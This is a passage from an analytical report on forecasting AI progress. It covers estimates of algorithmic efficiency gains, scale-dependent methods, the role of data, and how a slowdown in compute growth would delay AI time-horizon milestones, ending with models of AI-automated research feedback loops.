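The middle row is the best default. A fixed rate ignores experiments, and the bottom row assumes that extra labour is useless without extra compute, which is hard to reconcile with recent experience. According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), extra research labour, now coming from AI systems, has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a compute bottleneck, though Davidson thinks one could appear later. The weights are uncertain because they come from a single company. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them, have called for experiments to settle the question, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

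### How fast algorithms have been improving

Whichever option a forecaster picks, the forecast needs a starting rate for A. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they infer it from AI models whose training compute they can estimate. They may choose a level of performance and plot how much compute successive AI models needed to reach it, or they may fit a statistical model that separates the effect of compute from the effect of time.

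*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. People still quote this figure, usually rounded to three, but it covers only pretraining and predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

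Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family differ in training compute but share nearly all their methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute on time horizons. Time horizons have grown faster than compute alone would explain, and the excess implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher number because it measures how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Its headline figure is 60-fold a year, and the median of its trends is 16-fold. A commenter objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so the next model to match them looks like a great advance.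 Catch-up rates are the wrong input for a slowdown forecast, which predicts how good the best model will be.

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His review includes a 2025 follow-up to his earlier work and ends with his own best guess, which also counts post-training, the training stages after pretraining.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
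|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho's 2025 follow-up | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (median trend) | 16-fold | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 |

Ho explains that the ranges are enormous because most trends rest on a handful of models. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million. The 2024 study also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth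 rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Some agreement between sources is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time with Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of using models. But Amodei's number is one executive's impression, and price is not the same as training compute. The evidence supports little more precision than "several-fold a year".

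All these estimates also predate 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of that loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. Chip sales show no comparable jump. OpenAI may have put far more of its compute into individual training runs, or its methods and data may have started improving much faster. If methods and data are the explanation, the rates in the table are too low for a forecast that starts today.

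### Why some gains grow with scale

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient. Ho points out that the two designs don't look that different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with the older estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To find the inventions behind that gain, they replaced the modern components of a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with older ones, one at a time. The model had 3.6 million parameters, and they measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss after each replacement.

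Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, improved efficiency 1.17-fold. A newer way of representing word order improved it 1.44-fold, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved it by less than 5%. The separate gains from four of the changes multiply to 3.43, but when Gundlach and colleagues undid all four at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold. A forecaster who estimates progress by multiplying the gains announced in separate papers will greatly overestimate it.

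Two changes whose benefits grow with training compute made the difference. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers. The removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute for both designs, but faster for transformers, so the gap widens as runs get bigger. To reach the same loss as a modern transformer, an LSTM needs about 6.3 times as much compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Over that range, each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.6.

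The smaller change came when developers realised their models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Correcting the balance helps large training runs a lot but barely affects small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Source of efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Size |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
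| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year |

Measured in doublings, 88% of the total depends on scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000 could come from better data, smaller inventions or errors in the measured slopes.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the totals depend on extrapolating by four to five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning could have improved the LSTMs, and they did not test data or post-training.

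Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's results to estimate how much algorithms would have improved if training runs had never grown, which is the useful comparison for a forecast. At the scale developers reached by 2025, algorithms had become 21,400 times more efficient. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have become only 155 times more efficient. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, growing 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

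Even the lower rate may be too high for the future, because the one-time switch to transformers accounts for most of it. Forethought also cites evidence that "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text uses only part of the network, gains more with scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They counted it as a constant factor of two, while other studies found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. But larger training runs could make available useful methods that nobody can detect at today's scale, so Forethought doesn't think scale dependence clearly points to slower progress after compute levels off.

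### Finding new methods also takes compute

Gundlach and colleagues mainly show that known methods help more in bigger training runs. Researchers may also need large experiments to discover such methods in the first place. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) sorts innovations on this basis into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which do little for small models and may even hurt them. For example, multi-query attention, which saves memory, looked unimpressive when its inventors tested it on small models in 2019 but later became important in large ones.

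Josephson's team tested several innovations on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent innovations together improved efficiency about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates that the most important compute-dependent innovations, above all the transformer, improved it 10- to 50-fold or more, and attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent innovations. This split is rough, because the team classified innovations partly from the literature instead of testing each at several sizes, and because one of the three compute-independent innovations, FlashAttention, saves time rather than FLOP.

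DeepSeek-V3 is the obvious test case because US export controls limited its developer's access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. So a developer short of compute can still make a lot of progress. But the methods that mattered most, including mixture of experts, were compute-dependent and work best in large models. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals but far more than a university laboratory. Its success shows that a moderate shortage needn't stop algorithmic progress, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if nobody's compute were growing.

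Josephson also reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can run many experiments near the size of their largest models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains. If Josephson is right, developers don't need to run frontier-sized experiments constantly, but their experiments still have to grow.

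### How much of the progress is really better data

Better data is part of algorithmic progress and may account for most of it. Beren Millidge argued this, mainly from experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and proposed modelling data as a third term alongside compute and algorithms.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared how much better data and better models raised training efficiency. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Data contributed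 1.5-fold a year and models 1.2-fold.

These tests were small, with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Small models have little capacity, so junk text hurts them more than it hurts large models. Patel and Han think that strict filtering may even hurt large models, because it means training them many times on the same text. They also note that much research on model design was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that tests of small models can't measure. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 probably overstates the importance of data at the frontier.

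If data drives much of this progress, a compute slowdown should affect algorithmic progress less than the transformer story suggests. Companies improve data by paying people to write and check it, and by testing different mixtures on small models. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Ho also observes that AI abilities kept improving in a recent year when training compute hardly grew, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

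But data has limits too. Filtering can improve a fixed stock of human writing only so much, and generating text with AI systems takes compute.

### What a competition at fixed scale shows about diminishing returns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The model's size, the target loss and the hardware stay the same, so none of the speedup comes from growth in compute.

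Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, and adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster. New inventions made it only 1.6 times faster. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new idea, a better method of adjusting the network's internal numbers called Muon. Developers have since used it in much larger models. About a third of the later records introduced something new. On average, an invention made training roughly 2% faster, while a borrowed or adapted idea made it about 5% faster.

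This pattern fits a positive β, because contributors used up the published ideas and then had to work out smaller improvements themselves. But nobody recorded how many hours they spent or how many attempts failed, so the contest data aren't enough to estimate β. The borrowed ideas also came from a field whose compute was growing fast. If compute slowed everywhere, there would be fewer new ideas to borrow.

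The 31-fold figure can't be used directly in a forecast of A either, because many records came from making the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations. Hans Gundlach also used the contest to measure falling training costs, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Measured in FLOP, efficiency at this scale has improved only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019.

That is close to the 1.9-fold that Patel and Han found with small models and that Forethought calculates for a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Estimates that follow models as they grow are mostly threefold or higher. Scale dependence would produce this pattern, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the small tests also leave out post-training.

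### How double counting arises

Forethought's figure of 3.3-fold a year includes the effect of growing training runs. At fixed scale the rate is 1.9-fold, so growth in training compute must have supplied the remaining factor of 1.7. If that growth halves, the factor falls to its square root, 1.3, and A grows 1.9 × 1.3 = 2.5-fold a year, even if research continues at full speed. A forecaster who leaves A at 3.3 counts the factor of 1.7 twice, once in the past growth of C and again as an independent gain in A.

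Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake and count a slowdown in compute twice. A forecaster might use the ideas-production equation with experimental compute as the only input, and choose λ/β to reproduce the historical rate of 3.3-fold a year. Training and experimental compute grew together in the past, so the fitted ratio already includes the effect of scale. If both then grow half as fast, the equation gives 1.8-fold a year. Subtracting a further allowance for scale dependence would wrongly lower this to 1.4-fold.

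It is cleaner to split A before modeling a slowdown. The research equation then applies to the 1.9-fold part, while the 1.7-fold part depends on training compute. If researchers and experimental compute both matter, with the weights used earlier, halving compute growth means A grows about 2.1-fold a year.

How much of a measured rate of algorithmic progress comes from growth in scale depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to improve 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series shows no yearly improvement if the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant factor of two. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably compare their methods with those of a few months earlier. Both models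 would then be transformers, so the measured rate would exclude the transformer's advantage over LSTMs and include little growth in scale. Davidson is guessing about company practice and asks the companies to publish the data. Until they do, a forecaster should fully correct rates measured over a decade but only slightly correct rates that companies report from recent work.

Data can cause double counting too. Most published rates already include better data, so anyone who adds a separate data term has to take it out of A first. Training on the output of a larger model makes the two harder to separate. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, while using 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. If a compute slowdown delays the next large model, it also delays the small models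 that learn from it.

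## How to turn a compute slowdown into a delay

A projection of effective compute doesn't show when an AI agent will be able to do a month of someone's work, or how long a chip shortage would delay that. Whitfill and colleagues estimate both by linking effective compute to METR's time horizon. In their model, if growth in a developer's research compute halves, time horizons grow half as fast. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, but some of its assumptions have become less plausible over time.

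### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has three main assumptions:

- An AI model's time horizon depends only on the effective compute behind it, A × C.
- Experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, through the ideas-production equation.
- Time horizons and R&D compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. (R&D compute is training compute plus experimental compute, without inference.)

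The third assumption fitted the record well at the time. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's compute spending since 2018 from Epoch AI's data and OpenAI's nonprofit tax filings. They then converted dollars into FLOP, which took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons and compute both follow roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

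The derivation is easiest to follow in doublings per year. If A and C each double twice in a year, effective compute doubles four times. How much this lengthens the time horizon depends on an elasticity, γ (gamma), which is the number of times the horizon doubles when effective compute doubles once:

horizon growth = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

In the steady state of the ideas-production equation, A grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, E. Substituting this gives:

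horizon growth = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Now suppose the developer always splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total:

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Inside the brackets, the 1 is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of better algorithms.

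Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth only if γ stays the same as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it did stay the same, because horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, which leaves no room in the equation for γ to change. A constant γ means that the horizon follows a power law: multiplying effective compute by some factor always multiplies the horizon by the same amount. If the power law continues to hold, a forecaster doesn't need to know γ, λ or β, because past growth already reflects their combined effect:

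future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Separate estimates of the parameters give about the right answer. If γ is 0.454, λ/β is 0.95 and R&D compute grows fourfold a year, then C doubles twice a year and A doubles 1.9 times. Multiplying the total of 3.9 doublings by γ gives about 1.8 doublings of the horizon a year, or one every 6.8 months. Each input is so uncertain that some of this agreement must be luck.

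However, two straight lines on a chart can't show that one trend causes the other. The strict proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth comes from the assumption about experiments. If algorithms had improved at a fixed rate regardless of compute, the lines would have been just as straight, but halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a quarter.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

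Whitfill and colleagues tested one step in the reasoning, the power law between compute and horizon. If it holds, the models within each family should fall on a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for every family.

For this they used the same Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families as in their estimate of algorithmic progress. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single shared slope fitted them with an R² of 0.906. (An R² of 1 would mean that every series had exactly the same slope and no scatter.)

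The points level off at the top, which could mean that extra compute yields smaller and smaller gains, or could be a side effect of how Meta trained the Llama models. Meta trained all three sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the balance between model size and data differed and some models used their compute less efficiently. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published scaling law to estimate the least compute that could have reached each model's pretraining loss. Replacing actual compute with these estimates raised R² to 0.949.

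The 0.454 elasticity comes from the adjusted fit. At that value, multiplying effective compute by 10 multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and some of the levelling-off may be real. The test also can't check the model's most contestable assumption, that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, because algorithms barely vary within a family.

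### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own projection of its spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025 in *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

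In this scenario, the compute slowdown delays a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability by two years. It delays a one-month horizon by four years at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80%. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. They also released a web app that converts any other compute path, in dollars or FLOP, into projected time horizons.

### Why harder milestones slip more

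A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because AI systems are further from them when it begins and have to cover the remaining distance at the slower rate. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. An agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has further to go to reach one month.

Suppose growth in R&D compute suddenly falls to a fraction s of its old rate, and that a milestone was due m years after the slowdown begins. The remaining distance now takes m/s years, so the delay is:

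delay = m/s − m = m × (1/s − 1)

Suppose compute growth halves when an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, and horizons have been doubling every seven months. Then s is 0.5, and each milestone arrives m years late.

| Milestone | Doublings still needed | Due without a slowdown (m) | Arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) at 50% | 2.1 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
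| One month at 80%, if the agent's 80% horizon is now 8 hours | 4.4 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| One year (2,000 hours) at 50% | 5.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

The fraction s compares doublings per year, and it is easy to get wrong by comparing growth factors instead. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year and twofold growth is one, so a fall from fourfold to twofold gives an s of 0.5. A fall from fourfold to 1.5-fold gives 0.29, not the 0.375 that results from dividing 1.5 by 4. In general, s is the logarithm of the new growth factor divided by the logarithm of the old one.

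Fourfold annual growth in computing power is a reasonable starting point for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 GW, and more efficient chips raised growth in computing power to about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth in 2026.

The next table starts from that rate and shows how much three different slowdowns would delay a milestone. It is again an illustration.

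| Compute growth falls from fourfold a year to | Possible cause | s | Delay if due in 1 year | Due in 2 years | Due in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | The developer can no longer outgrow the world's chip supply | 0.66 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 2-fold | Spending grows only 1.3-fold a year | 0.50 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1.5-fold | Spending stops growing and only chips improve | 0.29 | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |

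The scenario in the first row could happen without an industry crisis. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

The formula doesn't work if compute stops growing altogether. It gives an infinite delay when s is zero, even though algorithms would keep improving for a while. Flat spending is milder because, as Epoch AI points out, the stock of chips can still grow for years.

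### How much depends on the spending plan

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the slowdown Whitfill and colleagues assumed. One week and one month of work are 2.1 doublings apart, which is 1.2 years at the old pace, but the delay for one month of work is about two years longer than the delay for one week. That implies an s of a little over a third. The dates are rounded to whole years, so the true value could be well above or below this.

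Their OpenAI series had been growing about as fast as time horizons, or roughly 3.3-fold a year. A little over a third of that rate is about 1.6-fold a year, not much more than cheaper chips would provide if research spending stopped growing. The 2033 date and the seven-year delay therefore come from a plan in which OpenAI nearly stops raising its research spending around 2030. Because the forecast also assumes that growth never speeds up again, that single year in the company's financial projection determines the delay of every distant milestone.

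OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports a projection from early 2026 in which training costs are $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. That leaves at most $343 billion for 2028 through 2030. Spending would therefore double in 2027 and then, if growth is steady, rise only about 1.3-fold a year.

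If calculation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the figure used earlier, and spending on experiments grows in step with training costs, compute would then grow about twofold a year, as in the table's middle row. The newer plan still contains a slowdown after 2027, but it would delay distant milestones noticeably less than the slowdown in the original projection.

Even those figures may be out of date. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation that puts OpenAI's compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026–2030. In February, OpenAI had told investors to expect around $600 billion. Stan warns that the two figures may not cover the same things, and neither comes with the yearly breakdown needed to recalculate s. Such plans are also limited as forecasts, because OpenAI can spend the money only if its investors and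 partners provide it.

### How the delay depends on what drives algorithms

In the version of the model that includes researchers as well as experiments, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They don't give the rate of compute growth used for this estimate. If compute grows fourfold a year, their equation gives 43%.

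This small gap shortens a four-year delay by nine months to a year, and it widens as the slowdown gets worse. If compute stopped growing entirely but hiring continued at the old pace, the horizon would still grow at about 14% of its old rate. However, Whitfill and colleagues note that the same investors pay for chips and salaries. If a funding shortage slowed hiring and compute equally, the reduction in horizon growth would return to 50%.

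Another kind of model gives shorter delays for near-term milestones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about verifying agreements to restrain AI development, makes the speed of progress depend on how much research compute a developer has, not how fast that amount is growing. Speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Progress therefore continues at a substantial pace even if compute stops growing.

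In that model, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year delays milestones due in one, two and four years by about 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2 years. Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives delays of one, two and four years. Part of the gap arises because they ignore the transition period, during which algorithmic progress slows gradually. For distant milestones, the gap levels off at about two years.

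The rest of the disagreement is about training runs. *Agreements Have a Clock* counts only research, while Whitfill and colleagues also count the direct effect of putting more compute into each new model. That effect disappears as soon as training compute stops growing. A forecaster who believes in both the transition and the direct effect should expect a near-term delay between the two estimates.

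The following table compares the options for a milestone due four years after compute growth halves from its fourfold rate.

| Assumption | Reduction in horizon growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone drives algorithms | 50% | 4 years |
| Researchers matter too | 43–45% | 3.0–3.3 years |
| The amount of research compute sets the speed of progress | Gradual | 2.2 years |
| Algorithms improve at a fixed rate | 26% | 1.4 years |

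About three years is the best default here, just as the mixed version was for algorithms.

Developers could reduce the effect of a compute slowdown by moving compute from experiments into training. They have room to do so because final training runs take only a small share of R&D compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, according to Epoch AI. If a developer raised that share from 10% to 40%, its training compute would quadruple, but its compute for experiments would fall by a third, which would eventually reduce algorithmic progress. On Whitfill and colleagues' parameters, the net gain would equal about nine months of progress at the halved rate. The shift would postpone the slowdown without changing the growth rate that follows.

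### Faster growth since 2024

Time horizons no longer follow the steady trend the forecast is based on. METR (2026) found that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on its newer set of tasks, or every 109 days on the older set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By November the horizon was about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the latest METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

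Growth in OpenAI's compute did not speed up to match, so horizons now grow about twice as fast as before for a given rate of compute growth. Something other than the quantity of compute must have changed, and a forecaster has to decide whether the change will last.

*METR Time Horizons* treats the faster growth as temporary and attributes it to developers quickly scaling up reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. On this account, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and can no longer grow faster than the total. The explanation is plausible, but Faisal's figure suggests that the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

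The delay depends heavily on the choice of trend. Suppose horizons are 40 hours in November 2026, compute growth halves at the start of 2028, and the milestone is a one-year horizon. If horizons double every seven months, they would reach the milestone in early 2030 without a slowdown, and the slowdown would add 2.2 years. If they double every 3.6 months, they would reach it in mid-2028 without a slowdown, and the slowdown would add about seven months. On this faster trend, horizons would pass one month in mid-2027, before the slowdown began and about six years earlier than Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of 2033.

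The formula still works in this case because s doesn't depend on how fast horizons were growing. But m does, so a forecaster who takes m from a trend that no longer holds will overestimate the delay.

### If extra compute buys less and less

Because the Llama and Qwen data level off, Whitfill and colleagues reran the forecast with diminishing returns, letting γ shrink as compute grows. The fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, though a more flexible curve will nearly always fit better. In this version, the slowdown delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. If each further step takes more compute than the last, a milestone that looked close falls far into the period of slow compute growth.

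They conclude that the delay would be at least as long as their main forecast if returns diminish, and at most that long if returns increase. Because a slight bend in the curve changes the delay so much, there is good reason to distrust any precise estimate of the delay for a distant milestone.

The record since then is evidence against this version. Models have already reached a one-week horizon, and growth sped up on the way there. Diminishing returns could still exist if new training methods have more than made up for them, as the reinforcement learning explanation would imply. In that case, the diminishing returns would show once those methods stopped improving so fast.

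Part of the problem may be the unit of measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

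Estimates of γ based on models that crossed the easy stretch will be too high. The same problem affects past horizon growth, which Whitfill and colleagues use directly. But Fithian found that outside that stretch, difficulty rises by nearly the same amount each time task length doubles. The milestones people now care about are all far above 30 minutes, so a power law may describe them better than it describes the past.

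### When AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues' main model does not include research labour, so it cannot represent a software feedback loop. They acknowledge this, and say that the forecast is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or only until such a loop begins.

Their version with researchers gives a rough idea of how much AI labour would cancel a slowdown. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year to keep horizons growing at the old rate, compared with the 1.6-fold growth in OpenAI's staff. No company could hire people that fast. AI labour might come close for a while, since Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but a compute slowdown would eventually reduce that growth too. The calculation also holds only if labour can replace experiments just as easily when experiments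 become very scarce, and forecasters of automated research disagree most about this.

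## How to model AI systems speeding up AI research

A developer that can't get more chips may still be able to add researchers if AI systems can do the research. A strong enough software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors, could more than make up for a compute slowdown. But if researchers can't make progress without running more experiments, a chip shortage will hold back automated researchers too. Forecasters who agree on everything covered so far can still disagree about whether takeoff will last months or decades.

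The research workforce could grow enormously. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all of that capacity. Even a hundredth of this workforce would far outnumber the company's staff, but the supply of chips for experiments would stay the same.

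### Forethought's model of the software feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their simulation on the day a company deploys AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The simulation assumes that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses to check the new systems for safety or legal problems. "Software" here includes every source of progress except compute, such as data and post-training.

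The result depends mainly on the initial speed-up, the returns to research (r) and the distance to the limits of software efficiency.

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves right after deployment. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, though most of their evidence suggests a higher figure. Five AI researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up when they were asked about the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median out of caution, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

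For the returns to research, r, Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 software doublings per doubling of cumulative research input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from a measurement in computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Measured value for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
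| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware, with new methods to discover at each size | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is a judgement. Together, the first two nearly triple the measured value and the last three cut it by 70%. The final figure is so close to 1 that a modest change to one adjustment could move it to the other side of 1.

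The distance to the limits is how much more efficient software could become, which Davidson and Houlden put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They estimate that a person's brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years of learning, and assume that training the AI researcher takes about 10²⁸ FLOP. Matching human learning would therefore be a gain of 4 orders of magnitude, give or take 2. They add another 4 to 10 because human learning is far from ideal. People live too short a time to learn from much data, and most of what they experience has nothing to do with their job. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork. The largest historical gain they cite is 2 orders of magnitude in three years.

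### A short sequence of doublings

Once AI systems do all the research, doubling the quality of software also doubles the research labour. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on whether the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the model, this gives a simple rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of p is 0.3, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed supply of compute. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

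Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. After an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The table shows what happens next if r stays constant.

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| 2nd | 14.0 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| 3rd | 17.3 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| 4th | 21.3 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| 5th | 26.2 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
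| 10th | 74.1 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
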